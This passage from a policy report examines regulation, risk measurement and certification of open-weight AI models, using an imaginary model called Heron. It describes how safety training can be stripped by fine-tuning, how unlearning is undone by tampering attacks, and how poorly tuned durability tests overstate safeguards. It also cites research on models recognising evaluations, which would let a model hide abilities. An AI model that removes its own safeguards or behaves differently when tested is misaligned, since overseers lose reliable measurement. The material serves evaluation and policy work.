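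Laws outside the Act cover some of the remaining cases. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalize distributing a program designed or adapted mainly for attacks on computer systems, if the distributor intends someone to use it that way. This might apply to a model fine-tuned for breaking into networks and sold to criminals. It fits Heron-Free badly, because the model will also help with cooking and tax returns, and its maker can say they only disliked refusals. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive raises the separate question of who pays after harm occurs.

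The publisher could also sue for breach of Heron's licence, but that threat has not deterred misuse much. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Tse and colleagues add that people often leave out the original licence's restrictions when they upload derivatives, so someone who downloads Heron-Free may never see the terms.

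### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Publishers of models on the market before the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models itself and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

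It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model, so for these models the threat of a fine is more useful than a recall order, mainly because it gives providers a reason to be careful before release.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems (such as those used in hiring) to December 2027 and August 2028. Many of those duties fall on the companies that build and deploy products, so for now the Act requires more of the publisher of a very capable model than of a company that uses it to make important decisions about people.

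The same amendment banned apps that use AI to create fake nude images of real people, starting in December 2026. The ban depends on what an app does, so the amount of computing behind the app shouldn't matter. This makes it a better way to regulate people who modify a model to cause one recognisable harm. A similar ban would be much harder to write for general-purpose models such as Heron-Free, whose harmful uses are hard to separate from their other uses.

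### Do the duties fall on the wrong people?

The main criticism of dividing duties is that the duties fall on the firms least likely to cause deliberate harm. The medical software firm will pay for the required tests and documents, while the maker of Heron-Free will ignore the requirements. If the rules are expensive enough to follow, honest firms may stop adapting open models, while the supply of models with their safety training removed stays the same.

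Supporters can reply that careless firms do harm too. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and most people will use open models through ordinary products. If a thousand firms adapt Heron and fifty damage its safeguards without noticing, a cheap test could protect many users. The required tests, and therefore their cost, should depend on what the product does, since a product that sorts invoices doesn't need the same tests as one that gives medical advice.

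They can also reply that anonymous modifiers depend on businesses that are easier to find, because Heron-Free reaches few users unless someone stores it, runs it or builds an app around it. Tse and colleagues regard hosts and deployers as the main remaining points of control after release. They would extend identity checks and monitoring to both, and want modifiers, hosts and deployers to have internal safety procedures. But the AI Act puts no general duty on websites to look for stripped models, so this reply supports a fuller scheme better than it defends existing EU law.

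Neither reply deals with a skilled person who downloads Heron, removes its safety training in private and uses it alone. Only the publisher can influence that case, and only before release. The EU's rules on systemic risk therefore matter more for catastrophic misuse than its rules on modifiers. But a publisher whose training stays below 10²⁵ operations may never have to consider the problem, unless regulators designate its model as posing systemic risk.

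With so many parties involved, each may also assume that another has done the work. Partnership on AI cites research suggesting that this can leave no one taking responsibility. Heron's publisher might expect modifiers to test their versions, while modifiers rely on the publisher's tests and the host assumes that both have checked. A law could reduce this risk by making each party pass on a short record of what it tested and changed. The medical software firm would then know that nobody had tested Heron's refusals after fine-tuning, and a deployer could avoid any derivative without a record.

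Legislators could also close the gap in the compute test by treating as a provider anyone who deliberately removes a model's safety training and redistributes the result, however little computing they used. They would need an exception for researchers, who remove safety training to find out how dangerous the stripped models are and sometimes share them with colleagues. The rule would rarely catch an anonymous uploader, but it would have more effect on businesses that openly sell stripped models and would give hosts a clearer legal reason to remove those models.

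## How much danger a stripped model adds

Each of the three positions makes sense given its estimate of the danger. Delaying the release of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, for tests is hard to justify if a stripped copy offers a criminal little more than a search engine does, but prosecuting a novice afterwards may come too late if the copy lets him do the work of a specialist. The evidence on how much stripped models help is fairly good for hacking and much weaker for biological weapons, and new models appear faster than researchers can test them.

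### Compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the increase in risk from deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology, such as web search. To measure it, they say, a researcher should name the attackers and their method, estimate the existing risk and describe the existing defences. The researcher should then show evidence that open models add to the risk, ask how easily defenders could respond, and state any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six couldn't show that open models had made anything worse, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

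Suppose a novice with a stripped copy of Heron can solve 60 out of 100 hacking tasks. The danger this copy adds depends heavily on what the novice would otherwise have used, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| What the novice would otherwise use | Tasks solved with it | Extra tasks solved with stripped Heron |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 20 | 40 |
| A closed model that refuses most harmful requests | 35 | 25 |
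| The best existing open-weight model, stripped | 55 | 5 |
| A closed model whose safeguards the novice has got past | 75 | None |

Supporters of release could correctly cite the last two rows, and opponents could correctly cite the first two. In the last row, though, the novice could still lose access to the closed model.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, but low for finding software flaws automatically. Attackers already had tools for finding flaws, and defenders could use the same ones. The low rating assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, invest in using them, and not fall far behind attackers as models improved. Models have since improved a great deal, so these assumptions need checking again.

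### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

In worst-case tests before gpt-oss was released in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They rewarded the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion weights, for answering harmful requests until it refused almost none.

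They then trained one copy for biology by having it search the web, answer specialist questions and spot errors that another model had inserted into laboratory instructions. They trained another for hacking on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives many of the results, along with scores for human experts and for o3, a closed OpenAI model.

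| Test | Comparison | Result for the hostile version of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Experts: about 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge | A strong individual expert: 63%; the experts' most common answers: 80% | Between the two |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | Median expert: 42% | Below the median expert |
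| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | A strong individual expert: 36.4% | Below the expert |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | o3 | Three points below o3 |
| Complete attacks on five simulated networks | o3 | None completed unaided, and none by o3 |

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the first test because it refused to answer, so removing its refusals made a very large difference. Removing them made almost no difference on the hacking tasks, because the released model never refused those. The extra hacking practice didn't help much either. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches too soon.

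OpenAI also compared the hostile gpt-oss with other models. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what a skilled person might get by tricking the public version. The hostile gpt-oss did worse than this o3 on nearly every test. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison. Partway through the testing, Alibaba and Moonshot released open-weight models that were about as good as gpt-oss at biology. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help available from open models but not significantly, which contributed to its decision to release the model.

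That conclusion was reasonable. OpenAI trained only its own model for harm, so the rival open models could probably have scored higher with similar training, which would make the real difference even smaller. But using o3 without refusals as a baseline also made the added danger look small, because most attackers could not have got that much help from the public version. The marginal risk of gpt-oss also fell when the two new rivals appeared, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

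### How later models overtook the comparison

Models have since become much better at long tasks, where gpt-oss failed. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on a set of long attack scenarios. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, released in July, can now solve some too.

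Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps, involves about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models, with their outer safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the leading closed models were able to run any code they chose for 20 of the flaws on average, while Kimi K3 never managed to.

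Kimi K3 may be more dangerous than its averages suggest, because it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). A person with a local copy can keep trying without losing an account. But the simulated network had no defenders or alarms, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert defenders to the attacker.

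The newer GLM 5.3 has come closer to a real attack. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers reported in October 2026 that it had turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. A regulator who still relied on the gpt-oss results would badly underestimate what an open-weight model can do.

Much less is known about biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but CAISI did not measure whether the answers were accurate or test any stripped versions. Stripping could change a lot for biology, as it did with gpt-oss, though it would probably have changed little for hacking, since GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing attacks.

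### The gap behind closed models

If closed models are the baseline, it matters how soon open-weight models catch up. The estimate of four to seven months that Hedlin cited comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest needed only a technical background, and the hardest ten years' experience in security. AISI then matched open-weight models with closed models that had similar scores and counted the months between their releases.

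GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a gap of four months. On the simulated network attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it used fewer scenarios. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller than measured.

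Other estimates vary. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI compared models' hacking skills. Epoch AI also tracks general ability, as do CAISI and Raschka.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
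| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM 5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | The most capable at each point | General | 4 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | About 6 |

Barry's figure may be higher than AISI's lower one because closed models made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026, or because the tests differ. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at eight to ten months on private tests but four to six on public ones. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private results are probably more reliable.

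Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate that the length of the hacking tasks leading models could complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a closed model with a four-month lead over open models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead about 2.8 times as long. The most recent closed models have beaten the trend, so their advantage may be larger. Open models are also improving quickly, so one that is six months behind today can do far more damage than one that was six months behind a year ago.

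### Recorded misuse and staged demonstrations

The best-documented harm from open models is their use to make sexual images of people without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents. People could already make such images with photo-editing software, but fine-tuned models made it much easier for non-experts to produce pictures of a particular person.

Criminals also sell access to language models advertised as having no safeguards. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT*, reports that the security company Sophos found one such service, Luciferus, on sale by subscription and able to write malicious software. Services like this may not run on stripped open-weight models. Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, reports that researchers traced a similar service, Kriminal.ai, to Grok, a closed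 model. Its customers didn't need open weights, though Grok's developer can at least try to cut the service off.

By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks terrorists' use of technology, had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. It links them to more than 70 deaths. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools. These totals don't show how many of the tools were stripped models or whether any attack would have failed without AI.

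The same organisation tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, with requests for help with terrorism, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. It compared them with what a competent person could find online in a similar time, which it estimated by having software run equivalent web searches. About a third of the answers gave substantially more help than the searches did. Two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. But compliance across the whole group rose from 17% to 42% when the testers claimed to be researchers instead of stating a harmful purpose. Stripping a model makes it much more likely to comply, but an attacker can often get help from an ordinary model by using a cover story.

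Staged demonstrations are weaker evidence because they show only that the models will answer dangerous questions. The CivAI demonstration that MacCarthy described used a stripped Chinese model. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington* describes an app by CivAI's co-founder, Lucas Hansen, that got "leading AI tools" to give what looked like instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. The article does not say whether those tools were open-weight. In April 2026, the Department of Homeland Security showed members of Congress models without safeguards answering questions about nuclear bombs, according to an account on the House Homeland Security Committee's website.

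### Why the record is thin

OpenAI has published reports on the abuse of its closed models, but no developer can monitor copies of an open-weight model running on private computers. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of misuse that involves closed models. Investigators who find malicious software often can't tell which model wrote it, or whether a person did. Court cases may reveal more, but they come months or years after the crime.

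A lack of confirmed cases is hard to interpret. Suppose 20 criminals use stripped local models in a year and investigators identify the model in 2% of cases, an invented figure because nobody seems to know the real one. The chance that investigators don't identify the model in any of the 20 cases is about 67% (0.98²⁰). With 100 such criminals, it is still 13%. Finding no cases would be good evidence against thousands of such crimes, but very poor evidence against a few dozen.

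### How small increases add up

OpenAI warned that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level even if no single release made much difference. Suppose ten models are released in turn and each raises the existing risk by 10%. If the risk starts at 100, it reaches 110 after the first release and 259 after the tenth, which alone adds nearly 24 points. A reviewer who compared each model only with the one before would see ten increases of 10% and might approve every model.

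Something like this seems to have happened with hacking. In November 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be only modestly better than an earlier DeepSeek model. Eight months later, a Moonshot model could sometimes complete a 32-step network attack.

A reviewer could avoid the problem by measuring every model against the risk at a fixed date or against an absolute limit, but the publisher of a later model could fairly complain about being penalized for other companies' decisions. By the time the tenth model is ready, the risk is already at 236. Refusing that model prevents a rise to 259 but doesn't remove the risk added by the previous nine.

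Existing models are the right baseline for estimating what one refusal would achieve. A fixed baseline is better for choosing a rule for all ten publishers, because such a rule could keep the risk near 100 if nobody outside its reach released equivalent models. DeepSeek's policy compares each planned release with a reference group of open-weight models, so it could allow the same drift as in the ten releases if DeepSeek keeps adding new models to the group.

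### Defenders' gains and the missing data

The example leaves out improvements in defence. If defenders remove a little over 9% of the risk after each release, the total stays at 100. If they remove 5%, it still rises to about 155 after ten releases.

Defenders have some advantages against hacking. Kapoor and colleagues point out that defenders have better access to the systems they protect, so they can use AI to search for flaws and signs of attack on a large scale. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, but only organisations with access to the best closed models can make full use of it. A small clinic without that access may get its first capable tool on the same day as attackers do, and may have nobody to use it.

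The Firefox result is a bad sign for defenders because it shows that even a fix can help attackers. A published fix reveals where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't received the update is still exposed. The most useful data would compare how long different organisations take to install fixes with how long open models take to turn those fixes into attacks. If most hospitals and water companies can install fixes before the models can turn them into attacks, publishing weights probably helps defenders overall.

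For biology, researchers could run a controlled trial with novices on a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. All three groups would have web search. The second would also have a closed model with its safeguards on, and the third would also have a stripped open-weight model. Comparing the third group with the first would measure the risk the stripped model adds beyond the internet, and comparing it with the second would measure the risk it adds beyond closed models. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that language models gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Those models were far weaker than current ones, and information may not be the main obstacle, so a new trial should test practical work.

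The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen, but researchers can check them only after an attack. In the meantime, police could record which model files they find on suspects' computers and whether the models still refuse harmful requests. Even a few hundred such records would help show whether criminals prefer stripped local models or trick closed ones.

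## What an assessor can certify about a model that others can change

An assessor could certify the exact files a publisher released, every version anyone could make from them, or a finished product built on one of those versions. Each certificate requires different evidence and stops being valid for different reasons, so a buyer who mistakes one for another can be badly misled.

### Three kinds of certificate

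A release certificate covers the files as published. Assessors test Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, as its publisher plans to upload it, and record a hash of the files. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the file produces a different string. Anyone who downloads Heron can recalculate the hash to check that they have the tested version. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, lists fixed versions and repeatable attack procedures among the advantages of testing open weights.

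Any change to the weights should void a release certificate for that copy. This would exclude the compressed copies that many people run, because compression changes the weights. Tse and colleagues list compression among the changes that can affect safeguards. Publishers could release their own compressed versions and have the assessor test those too.

A worst-case certificate covers the versions that other people could make. No assessor can test them all, so the certificate can only record what a capable team got Heron to do with a stated amount of effort. Removing Heron's refusals doesn't void the certificate, because the assessor has already removed them and measured the result. But the certificate no longer holds if someone modifies Heron well beyond what the assessor tried, such as by training it for months on specialist data, or invents a technique that draws more capability from the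 same weights.

A product certificate covers one system in one setting. For the medical software firm that adapts Heron, the assessor would test the firm's note-taking tool, including its adapted weights, its filters and its access to patient records. The certificate would stay valid if the firm changed the tool's logo, but it should lapse if the firm lets the tool send prescriptions, even if the weights stay the same.

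When the firm fine-tunes Heron on clinical notes, the release certificate no longer applies to its copy. The worst-case certificate still holds, but doctors can learn almost nothing from it about whether the tool is reliable. The firm needs a product certificate, or at least a new test of the model's refusals.

### Why questions and answers give only a lower bound

An ordinary test can show that a model gives dangerous answers, but it can't show that the model never will, because someone else may find a request that the assessor didn't try. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 word fragments than particles in the known universe. The worst behaviour an assessor finds is therefore only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave. Such a test also leaves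 out what an attacker can do by changing the weights.

To see how much this matters, Che and colleagues took a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights and used eight unlearning methods to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or the model's internal activity. Guessing would score about 25% on their multiple-choice test. These are the results for the original model and four of the methods:

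| Version of the model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper-resistant training | 28% | 29% | 36% |

After circuit breaking, the best prompt attack raised the model's score by only two points, but tampering with the model restored the score almost to its original level. An assessor who used only prompts would therefore wrongly conclude that circuit breaking had removed nearly all the knowledge. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading methods for removing knowledge.

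Tamper-resistant training held up much better, but the version that Che and colleagues tested could barely hold a conversation. It scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of written answers, compared with 7.8 for the original model. A certificate that reported the 36% without this drop would be accurate but useless to a buyer.

Tampering tests give a lower bound on what an attacker could get from a model, though Tse and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. A team that fine-tunes a model for a day learns what a day of fine-tuning can do, and someone with a month may get further. The bound is still much higher and more useful than one from tests without tampering.

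Models may also behave differently during tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with between 270 million and 70 billion weights, and found internal signals that distinguished tests from ordinary use. The distinction was clearer in larger models. This is a reason for assessors to train a model to do its best at a dangerous task instead of only asking it to, although it doesn't prove that any of the 15 models hid an ability.

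### Choosing the attacker

In worst-case testing, the assessor plays an attacker and has to decide how skilled that attacker is, what training data and computing power the attacker has, and whether the model gets tools such as web search. The assessor then measures how often the stripped and retrained model succeeds at the harmful task, and checks that it hasn't lost its general abilities.

An assessor can test a model at each of the four tiers of user that Tse and colleagues describe. An ordinary user tries published tricks and other ready-made tools. A skilled developer fine-tunes or edits the model on a single server with public software. A professional team can retrain all the weights and build software that lets the model carry out long tasks. The top tier adds private data and a budget like a model developer's. Ordinary users can download what a professional team has made, so a test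 that stops at the first or second tier will understate what they can do with the model.

It is hard to know what budget is enough, but testing at several partly addresses the problem. In an invented example, Heron solves 40 out of 100 hacking tasks as released, 68 after an attacker spends $1,000, 74 after $10,000 and 75 after $100,000. Spending more in the same way would probably add little. If the last figure were 90, the certificate should warn that Heron was still improving when the assessor's budget ran out.

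All this requires the model's weights. Anyone can get them after publication, but the results are most useful before it, so the publisher has to give the assessor early access. Training records help too, because an assessor who knows what the publisher filtered out of the training data can try to put it back. Publishers may worry about leaks, although this concern is less convincing when they are about to publish the same files. A leak would still matter a great deal if the model then failed the assessment. Testing on the publisher's computers would reduce the risk.

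### Matching the test to the model

Doing this for every small model on Hugging Face would be too expensive. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that most existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss the risks specific to open weights. They propose four ways to make evaluations proportional. They looked for these in 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found all four in one family and none in most.

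In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers rigorously tested their models with the safeguards removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harmful uses. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy, which requires some tests without guardrails, suggests that this may be changing.

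In law, proportionality also means that a regulator should not demand a burdensome test if a less burdensome one would work as well. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls for research on how much an evaluation must reveal to be worth requiring, and on which less burdensome evaluations work equally well. Che and colleagues found that three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well their 11 attacks worked, so an assessor might learn nearly as much from a few well-chosen attacks as from the full set. But the models in that analysis all came from one Llama model, and the pattern may not hold for others.

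Tse and colleagues would decide how much testing an open-weight model gets by comparing its abilities with those of the best closed models. A model that exceeds them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, one that matches them would get standard tests, and one well below them would get a simplified evaluation. This saves work, but the baseline rises as closed models improve. A model well below the leaders in 2028 could be more dangerous than any model available now and still qualify for the simplified evaluation. It would be safer to base the amount of testing on fixed levels of ability.

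### How durability tests mislead

A durability test measures how much work it takes to remove a safeguard. A less skilful attack by the assessor makes the safeguard look more durable, which is usually what the publisher wants. Casper and colleagues warn that results depend heavily on the attack's settings and the contents of the fine-tuning data.

Suppose an assessor fine-tunes Heron for 1,000 steps with much too low a learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. Heron still refuses harmful requests, so the assessor certifies that its safeguard survives 1,000 steps. A hobbyist then removes the refusals in 50 steps by using a learning rate ten times higher.

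Assessors can catch many such mistakes by running the same attack on a version of the model without the added safeguard. If the attack fails there too, the problem is the attack. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which tests a defence against the removal of safety training, required this check before the researchers trained the defence on any model. They treated stripped versions already published by others as evidence of the least an attacker could achieve. They also registered their rules before taking measurements and dated any later changes, which makes it harder to choose a flattering test afterwards.

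Another good practice, used in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), is to tune the attack separately for the protected and unprotected models and compare the time each takes on identical hardware. Elapsed time is easier to interpret than the number of steps, since each step may take longer on a protected model. The researchers' test on unsafe text, however, measured how well the models learned to predict that text, and they note that this doesn't show whether the models' own answers became more harmful. An assessor would have to check the answers as well.

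Testing a safeguard with a well-tuned fine-tuning attack still leaves other methods untested. People can also merge the model with another one, delete some of its weights or compress it. Casper and colleagues say that researchers have not yet seriously tried these methods against tamper-resistant models. If a certificate just calls a safeguard "durable", readers cannot tell which attacks were left untested.

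### The $20,000 safeguard

Suppose an assessor certifies that removing Heron's safeguard would cost $20,000, nearly 17 times the estimate for GLM 5.3. If one modifier pays that and shares the modified model with 10,000 people, the cost is two dollars per person. With 100,000 people it would be 20 cents, and the modifier may not charge them anything.

The $20,000 cost therefore deters only the first person to remove the safeguard. Suppose 1,000 people have the skill to remove it, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of paying to do so and publishing the result. The chance that at least one does is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If a tougher safeguard cut each person's chance to one in 10,000, the overall chance would be about 10%. Tamper resistance can be worth having, but only if it deters nearly everyone who could defeat it. It may also give defenders some time by delaying the first stripped copy.

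A certificate should state the cost of running a very large model separately from the one-off cost of removing its safeguard, because sharing the modified model doesn't reduce the running cost. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people will misuse the model.

### What the certificate should state

Using the same invented results, a worst-case certificate for Heron might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
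|---|---|
| Files tested | Heron 1.0, full and compressed versions, with their hashes |
| Ability as released | 40 of 100 hacking tasks |
| Ability after stripping and further training | 75 of 100 hacking tasks |
| Attacker | A professional team with public data, web search and $100,000 of computing |
| Attacks tried | Fine-tuning, direct editing and merging, with settings published |
| Not tested | Biology; training on private data |
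| Date of tests | 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or sooner if anyone gets a substantially higher score |

The most important entry in a certificate is what the model can do after its safety training is removed, because that finding still applies when the refusals are gone. It means little unless the certificate also states the attacker's budget.

Heron's files never change, but its certificate should still expire because the test results can go out of date. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason for longer, can raise its abilities well above what its developer advertised, and people keep finding better ways to do both. Comparisons go out of date as well, so a claim that Heron adds little to what people can already get needs frequent checking. The six-month term is a judgement, and a year might be reasonable for a weak model. Copies of Heron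 will stay on people's computers after the certificate expires, but hosts and buyers will know to look for newer results.

### The FRONTIER Act

The 22 July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* would create a system of licensed assessors. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and larger developers have more duties.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over the previous three years | Main duties |
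|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, including any risk assessments; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

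In the earlier example, Heron's training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the bill's threshold. The bill therefore wouldn't cover Heron, however dangerous it became after someone removed its safety training.

Each year, an auditor checks whether a company has substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor must have access to the relevant records and staff, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. But a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily.

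The verification organisation has a harder job, since it must judge whether the framework and the company's safety measures are good enough. The bill defines "good enough" as keeping the risk of catastrophe below the model's expected benefits, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about that. The organisation must report at least every six months, and within seven days if it decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The seven-day rule would work much like early expiry. The Commerce Department would license verification organisations and would have to revoke a licence if the holder's methods became obsolete.

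Under the bill, publishing a model's weights can count as a "substantial modification", a significant change in how a company makes the model available that calls for a new risk assessment. A company that had run the model only on its own servers would then have to publish a new report by the time it released the weights. This would suit staged releases like those of Moonshot and Z.AI. The similar term "material modification" refers to a significant change to a developer's safety framework, which a large developer must justify publicly within 30 days.

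Neither term clearly covers a stranger who alters downloaded weights. The bill counts the computing used for the original training together with any later fine-tuning, so a court might treat someone who fine-tunes a very large published model as a frontier developer. But the wording is ambiguous and may only concern companies that build on their own earlier models. The bill is clearer that if the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order suspending a model, the order also applies to fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it would probably not bind an unconnected person running a copy whose safety training has been removed.

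The bill does not expressly require anyone to remove a model's safety training before assessing it. The Commerce Department could add that requirement in its rules, and without it an assessment of open weights would miss most of the danger. Under one of the bill's definitions, a developer assessing catastrophic risk can disregard information that people can find elsewhere in a similar form, but not information available only from other general-purpose AI models. A publisher therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a rival model that gives the same one. This would prevent some of the gradual increase in danger that occurs when each release looks harmless compared with the last.

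According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would hire a licensed organisation to check whether their framework is adequate and whether they follow it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would also write voluntary guidelines on several security problems, including model tampering. These guidelines could give assessors a common method for worst-case tests.

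### What ISO/IEC 42001 attests

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for how organisations manage AI. An auditor checks that the company has assigned responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and effects, keeps records and corrects problems. The certificate covers the company's management system, not the safety of any particular model, and the standard sets no limit on how much a model may help a criminal once its safety training has been removed.

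The publisher of Heron could therefore hold the certificate, follow its procedures and still release a dangerous model. The standard is more useful for judging the medical software firm, because a firm with good procedures is more likely to notice that fine-tuning can weaken refusals and to test for it. Certificates of this type usually last three years, with yearly checks. Three years is reasonable for a company's procedures but far too long for a claim about a model, given that Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and its successor in October.

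Like ISO/IEC 42001, the yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act checks whether a company does what it has promised. The verification organisation also judges whether the promises are adequate. Neither the audit nor the verification organisation would necessarily produce a figure like Heron's 75 out of 100, but a host would still need such a figure to decide whether to accept a particular set of files.

### Watching a model after certification

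Developers can't centrally monitor open weights after release, according to Tse and colleagues, who cite the US standards agency's March 2026 report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). An assessor should therefore not treat a publisher's silence as evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

Tse and colleagues suggest indirect methods, such as looking for patterns of abuse on similar closed models, checking publicly posted derivatives and sharing warnings between companies. Casper and colleagues describe techniques that use only the weights to work out which model another descends from. These could help find untagged derivatives.

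Every few months, an assessor could also download the most popular public versions of Heron with the safety training removed and rerun the original tests. If one of them solved 85 tasks, the assessor would know that the figure of 75 was too low and could withdraw the certificate. This would miss private copies, including those belonging to the most capable attackers, but it would cost much less than a new worst-case test.

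### Does a certificate give false comfort?

Critics can fairly object that most people will read only the word "certified". Whoever uploads Heron-Free can copy Heron's certificate onto its page. A publisher can also design a safeguard to do well in a known test. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests encourages superficial safeguards. Assessors have a reason to be lenient if the companies they assess choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verification organisations from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, so losing their licence would be the main penalty for careless work.

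Supporters can reply that a narrow certificate is still better than the publisher's word. Anyone who compares the hashes will see that Heron-Free is not the certified model. A hospital choosing between two models could ask which one retained more of its refusals after harmless fine-tuning.

An insurer could use the same information to set its premium. Suppose it expects a 2% chance each year of a $1 million claim against the medical software firm if nobody has tested the tool since fine-tuning, and a 1% chance if somebody has. The test is worth up to $10,000 a year to the insurer (1% × $1 million), which could offer the firm a lower premium for having the tool tested. The insurer needs to know which files the assessor tested and how, but it doesn't need a verdict on whether Heron is safe in general.

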